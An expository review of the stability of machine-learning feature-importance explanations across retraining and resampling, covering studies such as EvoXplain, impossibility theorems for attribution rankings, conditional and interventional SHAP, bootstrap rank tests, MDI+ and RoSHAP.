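Retraining can change an explanation even when the training involves no randomness. Researchers usually tune a model by trying a grid of settings, and several settings may produce about equally accurate models. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) studied how the choice among such settings affects which genes a cancer study reports.

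Bensmail trained logistic regressions with a ridge penalty to tell tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail fitted 10,000 models, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 train-test splits. The setting $C$ controls the penalty, and a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. This kind of model has only one best solution for a given set of patients and value of $C$, so models within a split differed only because of $C$. Bensmail also explained every model in a split on the same 200 patients.

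Average accuracy was 98.4%, and models with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points. The strongly penalised models were slightly more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. The two groups' explanations differed much more. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for strong penalties in 73 splits but never for weak ones. The gene CCK was in the top 50 for weak penalties in 87 splits and for strong ones in only two.

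Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers. Each drew ten splits, tried ten values of $C$ on each, averaged the resulting 100 explanations and reported the top 50 genes. They did this with two grids, one centred on $C = 0.01$ and the other on $C = 10$. Average accuracy differed by 0.06 points between the grids. None of the 12 genes most typical of weak penalties appeared in any report from the grid centred on $C = 0.01$.

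If the researchers set aside the 25 genes common to both groups and chose the next ten for laboratory work, their two shortlists shared an average of 2.4 genes. If they set none aside, the shortlists shared an average of 6.8 of the ten.

Across seven grid positions, the centre of the grid correlated strongly with the $C$ of the single model that a report most resembled (Spearman correlation 0.92). For a grid from 0.01 to 10, that model shared 41 of the report's 50 genes, but its $C$ was typically about 0.02, less than a tenth of the value at the grid's centre. The report therefore mostly explained one model that the researcher had not deliberately chosen.

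These results apply to researchers who average explanations over a whole grid of settings. Many instead explain only the most accurate model, and Bensmail did not measure how often that choice would change which genes the explanation highlights. Correlated genes are a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the separate groups of explanations, since a ridge penalty affects how weight is shared among them. Replacing the genes with uncorrelated combinations removed the groups, but it also discarded much of the data.

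Bensmail also rebuilt a published workflow that predicts resistance to radiation from 22,835 genes in 915 tumours, and refitted it on 20 random splits. Two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. The splits changed the training patients as well as the model. When Bensmail explained one model on two separate groups of 40 patients, the top-50 lists had a Jaccard index of 0.89, compared with 0.11 for two models explained on the same 40 patients. Differences between the test patients therefore account for very little of the disagreement.

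### Which kinds of model vary most

Caraker and colleagues also trained neural networks on the breast cancer data, and Bensmail retrained boosted trees and a deep network on the gene data, changing only the seed. Two other studies add random forests to the comparison. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether medical shipments went by air or surface transport. They trained each kind of model 100 times, changing the seed and the data split, and compared the SHAP rankings from the first 20 runs. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compares SHAP rankings across seeds for elite football data.

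In the table, cosine similarity is 1 when two attributions are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites.

| Data | Measure | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Unstable pairs (lower is better) | 37–42% | not tested | 87% |
| Freight | Top-5 Jaccard index | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Football | Spearman correlation | not given | 0.990 | 0.909 |
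| Genes | Mean cosine similarity | 0.984 | not tested | 0.857 |

Neural networks were the least stable in every row, although 0.909 is still high. The freight figure is for a baseline network rather than the largest one tested.

Some of the difference between trees and networks could come from the explainer, because Caraker and colleagues used TreeSHAP for trees and the noisier Kernel SHAP for networks. To check, they explained one network 20 times with different background rows. Only 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 rows and 4% with 200, so most of the 87% came from retraining.

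SHAP scores agreed closely across most runs of the deep network on the gene data, but in most splits a few of the 100 runs had nearly opposite scores. SHAP was explaining the network's raw score for one class, whereas the predicted probability depends on the difference between the two classes' raw scores. Adding the same amount to both raw scores changes the score SHAP explains but leaves the probability the same. The reversed attributions therefore don't prove that those networks classified tumours differently. LIME's explanations, which were of the probability itself, showed no separate group of runs.

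How stable logistic regression's explanations are, relative to those of other models, depends on the measure. On the freight data, its full feature rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree methods. Most of the 47 features had little importance in the tree models, and small changes kept reordering them. But the tree models' top five features were the most stable of all.

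None of these studies measured lasso. Caraker and colleagues derive that it gives all the credit to one of several correlated features, while a random forest shares the credit more evenly as it gains trees. Sharing credit evenly doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two almost equal scores. A forest's scores may therefore change little while their order flips often.

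Stability also depends on the importance measure. On the breast cancer data, 91% of pairs were unstable under permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after shuffling a feature, compared with 41% under TreeSHAP in the same comparison. *Local MDI+* (2025) reports a similar dependence for random forests, where the number of different features that entered the top group over five refits varied with the importance method.

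### What retraining can test

Attributions can differ between retrained models without being wrong. In the freight study, models of different kinds had accuracies within four percentage points of each other, yet the average Jaccard index between their top-five feature lists was only 0.44. Balfaqih and Arief then replaced each model's five highest-scoring features with their average values. This changed predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. The attributions therefore did identify features that each model used, and those features differed between models.

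Retraining can test claims about the data or the training procedure, for example that perimeter is a better predictor of cancer than area. Caraker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no single ranking of correlated features can match every equally accurate model.

Agreement between retrained models is also limited evidence about the world, because the models share the same data and often the same biases. Bensmail points out that when a gene keeps reappearing, the training procedure reliably produces that result, but the result may not reflect the underlying biology.

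A refused applicant can fairly object that the bank's stated reason depended on chance during training, but that objection is about how the bank chose its model. To show that the attribution misdescribes the model, the applicant would need to test that model itself.

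## Proofs that some importance rankings cannot be stable

When two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are almost perfectly correlated, the models $f = a$, $f = b$ and $f = (a+b)/2$ make nearly the same predictions, but their SHAP scores differ. At the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the scores of $a$ and $b$ are $(1,0)$ for the first model, $(0,1)$ for the second and $(½,½)$ for the third. No single ranking of $a$ and $b$ can match both of the first two models, and neither more data nor a better explainer would change that. In May 2026 Caraker and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem.

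### The theorem and its proof

Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example its average absolute SHAP score. Write $j \succ k$ if a ranking puts $j$ above $k$. The theorem concerns three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking has $j \succ k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** for every two features, either $j \succ k$ or $k \succ j$, so there are no ties.

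(This is a different property from the completeness of integrated gradients.)

Suppose that one model $f$ gives feature $j$ more importance than feature $k$, and another model $f'$ gives $k$ more than $j$. Then no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable one must keep the same order for both models. That order is unfaithful to $f'$ if $j$ comes first, and to $f$ if $k$ comes first.

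The definition of "faithful", as worded, also rules out ties, because a tie between $a$ and $b$ does not put $a$ first for the model $f = a$. Faithfulness and stability would then conflict even without completeness. Completeness matters only if "faithful" means that a ranking never reverses a model's order but may leave a pair tied. Caraker and colleagues offer ties as a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, so they need this weaker definition, and the proof still works with it.

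The theorem nearly restates its premise, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared it with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and found the resemblance superficial. Arrow's theorem covers rules that take every voter's preferences into account, whereas the attribution theorem is about one fixed ranking that has to agree with each model separately, which is impossible if the models disagree. It is harder to determine when equally good models do disagree.

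### When equally good models disagree

If a model relies more on $a$ than on $b$, swapping the two inputs before they reach it creates a second model that relies more on $b$. The two models have the same expected error if swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and the outcome unchanged. Most kinds of model can use either input, so training could have produced the second model instead. If the training procedure also treats the two inputs alike, both orders are equally likely and the flip rate is one half. This last step assumes that exact ties essentially never happen, for which Caraker and colleagues give only an informal argument.

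Real features are rarely interchangeable. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap in importance between two features over many training runs, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that gap. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the share of models that rank the feature that is less important on average first is $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. When $\Delta = \sigma$, this share is 16%, and the flip rate, which is the chance that two independently trained models order the features differently, is $2 \times 0.16 \times 0.84$, or 27%.

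Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs of features from six datasets. It was accurate when $\Delta/\sigma$ was at least 0.5. For the most closely matched pairs, it predicted reversals in 40% of cases, but they measured reversals in only 18%. A 50% reversal rate is therefore the limiting case for perfectly interchangeable features, and closely matched real features were usually more stable.

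Importance rankings can reverse even when the inputs are uncorrelated. If the outcome is $a + b$ and the inputs are independent, one training run may give them weights of 1.01 and 0.99, and the next may swap those weights. This reverses the ranking but hardly changes the scores. Correlation allows the scores to change drastically, from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, with almost no effect on the predictions.

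### How unequal the scores become

The size of that change depends on how unequally a model divides credit between two features that deserve the same amount. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive a formula from a simplified account of training. Suppose the first tree uses $a$, whose correlation with $b$ is $r$. From then on, $b$ can contribute only the part of its variation that $a$ does not already predict, which is a share of $1 - r^2$. If $T$ later splits are divided in the proportion 1 to $1 - r^2$, then

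$$n_a = \frac{T}{2-r^2}, \qquad n_b = \frac{(1-r^2)\,T}{2-r^2}, \qquad \frac{n_a}{n_b} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

With 100 splits and a correlation of 0.9, $a$ gets 84 and $b$ gets 16, a ratio of 5.3. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, their importance scores have the same ratio.

The researchers then counted the splits in real boosted models trained on simulated data.

| Tree depth | Ratio at $r = 0.3$ | Ratio at $r = 0.7$ | Ratio at $r = 0.9$ |
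|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula overstates the ratio at every depth, partly because a single split captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing $r^2$ with $0.64r^2$ gives a ratio of 2.1, close to the 1.99 measured for trees with one split. This correction does not explain why trees of depth 3 divide their splits almost evenly, or why trees of depth 10 favour one feature even when the correlation is low. The formula gives an idealized explanation of why boosting favours one feature, but it does not reliably predict by how much.

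For lasso, the ratio is infinite if the model keeps one feature of a correlated group and drops the rest, as $f = a$ does. Caraker and colleagues state that the ratio is infinite for any positive correlation, but lasso does not always drop features. If the outcome is $a + b$ and the correlation is 0.5, lasso with a mild penalty and plenty of data shrinks both weights equally and keeps both features.

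In a random forest, each tree is trained separately, so an early choice gives neither feature an advantage later. Suppose each tree uses feature $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. With 100 trees, a typical split is 55 to 45, a ratio of 1.22. With 10,000 trees, it is 5,050 to 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. As the number of trees $T$ grows, the ratio approaches 1 at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, although the argument for this is informal. In this example, chance still determines which feature leads, however many trees there are. For neural networks, the researchers derive no general ratio.

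### What the computer check covers

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The main theorem requires only that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. The ratio for boosted trees also requires the split counts above and an importance score proportional to them.

That proportionality is only approximate. In 50 boosted models of the breast cancer data, the researchers divided each feature's SHAP importance by its number of splits. The ratio's standard deviation was 35% of its mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth 6. Some of their results about averaging many models require the stronger assumption that the constant of proportionality is the same in every model. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from these assumptions, but experiments are needed to test whether real models satisfy them.

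The check also exposed errors. An early version assumed that each correlated feature ranks first equally often in any collection of models. This balance fails in a collection of identical models, and assuming it led to a contradiction. The corrected version assumes balance only in the theorems that need it.

### Ties, single models and groups

A method can avoid the theorem's impossibility result by giving up completeness and reporting $a$ and $b$ as tied. Averaging scores over many models brings them closer to a tie, since the average of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $(½, ½)$. But a finite collection rarely contains equal numbers of each model. If 13 of 25 models are $f = a$ and 12 are $f = b$, the averages are 0.52 and 0.48, so someone still has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

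The other option is to give up stability and describe only one model, which is enough for a bank explaining a decision its current model has already made.

Caraker and colleagues argue that every method that produces a definite ranking belongs to one of these two families. The theorem does not rule out reporting instead that $a$ ranks above $b$ in, for example, 60% of retrained models.

They also recommend reporting the total importance of a correlated group. In the opening example, the scores of $a$ and $b$ add up to 1 in all three models, so the total is stable even though the split between them varies. An applicant could learn that income and debt ratio together were the main reason for a refusal, without an arbitrary choice between the two.

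### Why conditional SHAP does not always help

Conditional SHAP seems like a natural remedy, because it uses the features it knows to estimate the ones it treats as absent. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. For the model $f = a$ and the input $(1,1)$, knowing only $b$ now raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9. The two orders of joining then give these credits:

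| Order of joining | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

For $f = b$ the scores are reversed, 0.45 and 0.55. Conditional SHAP therefore makes the scores more stable by cutting the gap between the two features' scores from 1 to 0.1, but the two models still rank the features in opposite orders.

The drawback of this stability is that $b$ now gets 45% of the credit in a model that never uses it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that conditional scores can mislead. The usual alternative, interventional SHAP, fills in absent features independently and gives $b$ a score of 0.

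Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP to prefer. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional version tests models on unrealistic combinations of features.

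*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) draws the same distinction. In the 2020 paper's lending example, interventional scores were the better guide to changing a model's prediction. In its biological example, which used lasso, conditional scores identified more of the features that truly mattered. Interventional scores did better in that example when the model was an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads weight over correlated features. Either the model or the explainer can therefore spread credit over correlated features.

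Caraker and colleagues prove that their theorem extends to conditional SHAP when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. If the effects differ enough, the ranking can become stable, but their experiments don't establish how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9, one experiment still had a flip rate of 40% when the effects differed by 0.5. In another, flips disappeared at a difference of 0.2, but that experiment used the interventional mode of the standard SHAP software, which the researchers caution is not an exact version of conditional SHAP.

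### A limit that applies to a single model

Sticking to one model avoids the conflict between models, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different limit that applies even then. It considers someone who uses a feature's score to infer what the model would do if that feature changed. For example, a refused applicant might use the score for savings to decide whether to save more.

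Their theorem covers explainers that are both complete and linear. An explainer is complete, as defined earlier, if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem as proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

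Suppose a model's output $f(x)$ depends on savings $x$, the applicant has $x = 2$, and the baseline is $x = 0$. Completeness requires the score for savings to be $f(2) - f(0)$.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(2)$ | Score | Effect of saving slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| $x$ up to 1.5, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| $x$ up to 1, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | output falls |

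The first two models have the same score but respond to extra savings in opposite ways. The third has a score of zero, yet its output is sensitive to savings. Bilodeau and colleagues note that a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that a rule had no effect.

Any procedure that predicts the effect of saving more from the score alone will, given a score of 1, predict "falls" with some probability $h$. It is therefore right about the second model with probability $h$ and about the first with probability $1 - h$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. The theorem generalizes this. If a procedure must work for every model in a rich class, its guaranteed accuracies on the two kinds of behaviour cannot add up to more than 1.

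The proof depends on two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood in question, as it does here, where 0 is far from 2. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. One can then always adjust the distant pieces to give the score any desired value without changing the model near the applicant. Standard neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. The theorem covers the interventional version of SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version for future work.

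### Typical models and the worst case

Requiring a guarantee for every possible model is demanding, and training may rarely produce a model that reverses direction just before an applicant's savings level. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study average performance. One simple family of models they consider is $f(x) = cx^2 - x$, where $c$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. At $x = 1$, the slope is positive when $c > 0.5$, but the score is positive only when $c > 2.5$. The score and the slope therefore have opposite signs for 30% of the models. More generally, they prove that this error rate is between 25% and 50%, assuming the baseline averages zero.

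They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attributions had correctly predicted which way the output would move and whether it would be unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

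The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because the experiment treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Even for a linear model with weight $w$, SHAP's score is $w$ times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so an applicant with below-average savings gets a negative score for savings when saving more would help. Dividing the score by that difference would fix the problem for a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their test because applied studies had used scores this way, so the experiment is a fair warning about common practice. Their theorem is stronger, since it rules out a correction that works for every model in a rich class.

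### Questions that remain answerable

The theorem does not rule out answering narrower questions. A gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, because it measures the model's local rate of change. The more sharply the model curves, the smaller the change must be.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about when explanations are informative, meaning that they narrow down the set of functions the model could plausibly be. Gradients are uninformative by this standard if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't limit what such a function does a short distance away. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, so knowing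 in advance that a model is simple can make its attributions useful.

Querying the model directly avoids the problem. The bank can rerun its model with a larger savings balance and compare the outputs to see whether saving more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries will detect sensitivity to a feature, provided there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

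For example, suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in a feature. If it moves by at least 0.01 anywhere in a range of width 0.05, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Eleven random queries would detect the change with 91% probability.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar check for a watermark covering ten pixels needs about 20,000 queries.

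## Bootstrap and subsampling tests of importance rankings

Resampling estimates how much an importance ranking depends on the particular rows in a dataset. To bootstrap a ranking from $n$ rows, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Draw $n$ rows at random with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train the model on this sample with the usual settings.
3. Compute each feature's importance and rank the features.
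4. Repeat the first three steps a few hundred times.

Repeating the analysis on bootstrap samples or subsamples gives a distribution of ranks for each feature. For example, savings might rank first in 62% of repeats and in the top three in 97%. The practice follows the stability principle in Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier's "veridical data science" framework, by which a finding should still hold after reasonable changes to the data and the analysis.

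### What each procedure varies

A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original rows, because each row has a $(1-1/n)^n \approx 37\%$ chance of never being drawn. The missing rows, called out-of-bag rows, can serve as test data.

Subsampling instead draws a fraction $q$ of the rows without replacement. If $q$ is large, the samples share most of their rows, and the rankings may agree for that reason alone. For a simple average, the variance between subsamples is $(1-q)/q$ times the variance between entirely new datasets of $n$ rows. The standard deviation between 80% subsamples is therefore only half that between new datasets, while for 50% subsamples the two are about equal. Importance scores are more complicated than averages, but agreement across 80% subsamples is still likely to overstate how stable the rankings would be on new data.

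| Procedure | Model | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap or subsample the training rows | New each time | The rows in the training data |
| Change only the training seed | New each time | Chance during training |
| Resample only the rows to explain | Fixed | The rows over which importance is averaged |
| Rerun the explainer | Fixed | The explainer's random draws |

### An index for top-k lists

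Raw overlap between lists can be misleading because some overlap occurs by chance. With only four features, any two top-3 lists share at least two features. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five properties that a stability measure should have, including a correction for chance. None of the 15 existing measures they examined had all five, so they proposed a new measure.

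Suppose $M$ resamples each produce a list of selected features out of $d$. Let $p_f$ be the share of lists that include feature $f$, and let $\bar k$ be the average length of a list. The index is

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,p_f(1-p_f)$$

The variance $s_f^2$ is zero if every list includes the feature or none does. The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce. Identical lists therefore score 1, and random lists score 0 on average.

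Two top-3 lists that share two features score 0.59 if there are 16 features in total, 0.47 if there are eight, and −0.33 if there are four. The last score is negative because two random top-3 lists drawn from four features would share 2.25 features on average.

The index treats every feature as distinct. If half the lists include a tumour's perimeter and the other half its area, the index counts this as instability, although the two measurements carry nearly the same information. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019) address this problem in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*.

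### Confidence intervals for ranks

Bootstrap resamples centre on the gap in importance observed in the original data, which may be due to chance, so the resulting distribution of ranks is not a confidence interval for the true rank. If two features have equal true importance but one leads by two standard errors in the original data, about 98% of resamples will also rank it higher.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, found in simulations that simple bootstrap intervals did not always cover the true ranks as often as they should. Their own method tests every pair of features. For a fixed model, it takes the difference between two features' absolute SHAP scores on each row and runs a paired t-test on those differences. It then adjusts for the number of tests, since 30 features make 435 pairs. If rank 1 is the most important, the interval for feature $j$ runs from

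$$1 + \#\{\text{features significantly above } j\} \quad\text{to}\quad d - \#\{\text{features significantly below } j\}$$

Suppose savings and loan duration both score significantly higher than credit history and loan amount, but the scores within each pair don't differ significantly. Savings and duration then each get the rank interval 1–2, and history and amount each get 3–4. The list of possible top features contains both savings and duration.

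The intervals are simultaneous, meaning that the probability that they all contain the true ranks is at least the chosen level. In simulations with a 90% target, they all contained the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. The method can fail when a few rows have extremely large scores.

Neuhof and Benjamini also explained a fixed model of bicycle hire using many samples of 50 rows. One ranking appeared in 69% of samples and another, which swapped working day and month, in 29%. More rows would make the ranking more stable here, because the model is fixed and its importance ranking is based on averages over rows.

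### Verifying a single explanation

An applicant's explanation involves one row, so there is nothing to average over except the explainer's random draws. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a SHAP or LIME ranking is correct despite that randomness. They start with the highest-scoring feature and compare it with all the others. When the runner-up is its closest rival, the leader passes if

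$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1+\sigma_2^2/n_2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where $\hat\phi$ is a feature's estimated score, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single draw and $n$ the number of draws. If the leader passes, the next feature faces the same test against those below it, and so on until one fails. All the ranks verified up to that point are correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Another version checks only that the top $k$ features are the right ones, in any order.

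The researchers ran SHAP 50 times on each of 30 inputs from five datasets. For every input, the share of runs that verified something false stayed at or below $\alpha$. But a run that verified nothing counted as error-free, so a low error rate does not show that the test is informative. On the German credit data with $\alpha = 5\%$, the test could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

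A bank could keep sampling until the ranking passes, but repeated checks give chance more opportunities to produce a pass. StableSHAP, one of two algorithms that Goldwasser and Hooker propose, avoids this by discarding the draws for any two features that fail and drawing new ones. It needs about

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

draws for each feature. With a gap of 0.02 and standard deviations of 0.2, that is about 770. StableSHAP verified the order of the top five on all five datasets, with error rates within the limit. The other algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, keeps its earlier draws and applies a stricter test. It verified the order of the top five for every input in only one of ten combinations of dataset and error limit.

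For LIME, a modified version of S-LIME kept errors within the limit but could not verify the top five on two of the datasets.

### A significant gap can still reverse

Caraker and colleagues propose a similar test for retraining. They train $M$ models and record the gap in importance between two features in each. If $\bar D$ is the mean gap and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation between models, the test statistic is

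$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M}$$

They call the order stable if $Z$ is at least 1.96, and state that a single model then gets the order wrong at most about 2.5% of the time, apart from a correction for the finite number of models. That figure is far too low, for example when the gap is normally distributed with a mean of half its standard deviation.

| Models trained | $Z$ | Result of the test | Chance that one model reverses the order |
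|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | Unstable | 31% |
| 25 | 2.5 | Stable | 31% |
| 100 | 5.0 | Stable | 31% |

Training more models raises $Z$ because it makes the estimate of the average gap more precise, but it does not make any one model more reliable. The flip rate, which compares two independently trained models, is 43% in every row of the table.

The paper's formula for the chance of a reversal, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt M)$, also gives 31%. It would give the paper's figure of 2.5% only if $M$ were 1. With $M = 25$ models, a pair that barely passes has a 35% chance of reversing in any one model. For that chance to be 2.5%, the mean gap must be 1.96 standard deviations, so $Z$ must be 9.8.

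The breast cancer results show the same problem. The test flagged 47 pairs of measurements, all of them unstable, but missed roughly 70% of the about 160 pairs with flip rates above 10%. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that it misses moderately unstable pairs. The ratio $|\bar D|/\hat\sigma$, without the $\sqrt M$, is a better guide to a single model's ranking. Across six datasets, each of the 228 pairs with a ratio above 1.96 reversed less than 5% of the time.

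A significant $Z$ does support a ranking based on the average of all the models. In the example, the average of 25 models would put the wrong feature first only 0.6% of the time. The bank can rely on the test when reporting that average, but not when explaining decisions with one of the 25 models.

This objection applies to the rank intervals that Neuhof and Benjamini compute from 10 or 40 retrained random forests on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. With enough forests, the intervals could separate two features whose order still varies from forest to forest. The objection does not apply to Goldwasser and Hooker's test, because extra draws make the reported scores more precise.

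Patel makes a related point about the experiment on age bands, calling significance "cheap" because 120 paired comparisons can detect even small systematic changes.

### MDI+

Some researchers have tried to make the importance measure itself more stable. The usual measure for random forests, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the spread of outcomes. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, prove that for a single tree it is equivalent to a familiar regression statistic:

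$$\frac{\mathrm{MDI}_k}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i^{(k)})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2} = R^2$$

Here $\hat y^{(k)}$ is the prediction from a regression that uses only the tree's splits on feature $k$. MDI measures fit on the same rows used to choose the splits, so overfitting raises a feature's MDI.

Their alternative, MDI+, adds the feature's original values to the regression, penalises large coefficients and predicts each row from a regression fitted without that row. Users can also replace $R^2$ with another measure of fit, such as one less sensitive to outliers.

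The researchers used the activity of 5,000 genes in 472 cancer cell lines to predict responses to 24 drugs. They repeated the analysis on 32 random splits, with 80% of the cell lines for training, and counted how many different genes entered the top ten across the splits. MDI+ had the fewest for 22 of the 24 drugs. It was also the most stable measure in a study of breast cancer subtypes, and its advantage on the drug data remained when only the random forest's seed changed. The 80% splits probably make all the measures look more stable than they would on new data, but all the measures were compared on the same splits.

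Stable rankings can still be wrong, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared them with earlier findings. MDI+ ranked all but one of the known gene predictors in the top five for their drugs. It ranked the exception 17th, while the other measures ranked it between 22nd and 53rd. *Local MDI+* extends the method to single predictions, and there it was again more stable across refits than competing methods.

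### RoSHAP

In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on three different splits of a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. The models all classified their test patients perfectly, but their top three genes differed. The researchers therefore rank features by the distribution of their SHAP scores over many bootstrap samples.

For each sample, they refit the model, compute SHAP on the out-of-bag rows and add up the absolute scores for each feature. If $P_0$ is the share of samples in which this total is zero, $m$ is the median of the nonzero totals and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the totals, the feature's score is

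$$\mathrm{RoSHAP} = (1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

RoSHAP measures both importance and consistency, so a feature that usually contributes less can rank higher. A feature that is never zero, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, scores 20, while another with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, of which only ten mattered. With 1,000 bootstrap samples, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12 and the lowest ranked 85th. With ten samples, eight were still in the top 12, but the lowest fell to 317th. The same four features ranked first in both cases, though in different orders. A single SHAP run gave almost no importance to the strongest feature. However, a plain average over the same bootstrap samples might have done as well, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of the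 formula from that of repetition.

The argument for using only a few samples is that a feature's total should be approximately normal, so a median and a standard deviation can summarise it. The proof assumes that a feature's scores on different rows are independent. But the rows in each bootstrap sample share one model, and if that model drops the feature, all its scores become zero. The proof also assumes that a few rows don't dominate the total. The researchers found that this assumption fails on the leukaemia data, where they used 500 samples and estimated the distributions directly.

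On real data, they judged the rankings mainly by how well models performed with only the top features. On a dataset of musk molecules, the choice of importance measure made little difference, probably because many features carried similar information. Testing performance this way can show that a short list of features is useful for prediction, but not that its order is stable.

### Deciding what to report

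When part of a ranking is unstable, a researcher can report only the stable ranks, treat the other features as tied, or leave them unranked. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure suits the first option because it stops at the first rank it cannot verify. If a test verifies the set of top features but not their order, a bank can still list the main reasons for its decision on an applicant without ranking them.

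When correlated features tie, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting both the group's total importance and the estimated flip rate within it. They also suggest describing the features as interchangeable. That may be true for prediction, but it may not be true when advising an applicant, who can change their savings but not their age.

Merging three features into one tie can also hide a difference that the data support. For example, the tests may fail to separate savings from duration, or duration from history, and still find that savings matters more than history. A failure to find a difference may only mean that there were too few resamples or rows, so a report should give the interval or flip rate as well as the tie.

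If even the top feature fails the test, the most cautious choice is not to rank the features at all. A lender that must give reasons by law may not have that option, and would need to draw more samples or explain the decision another way.

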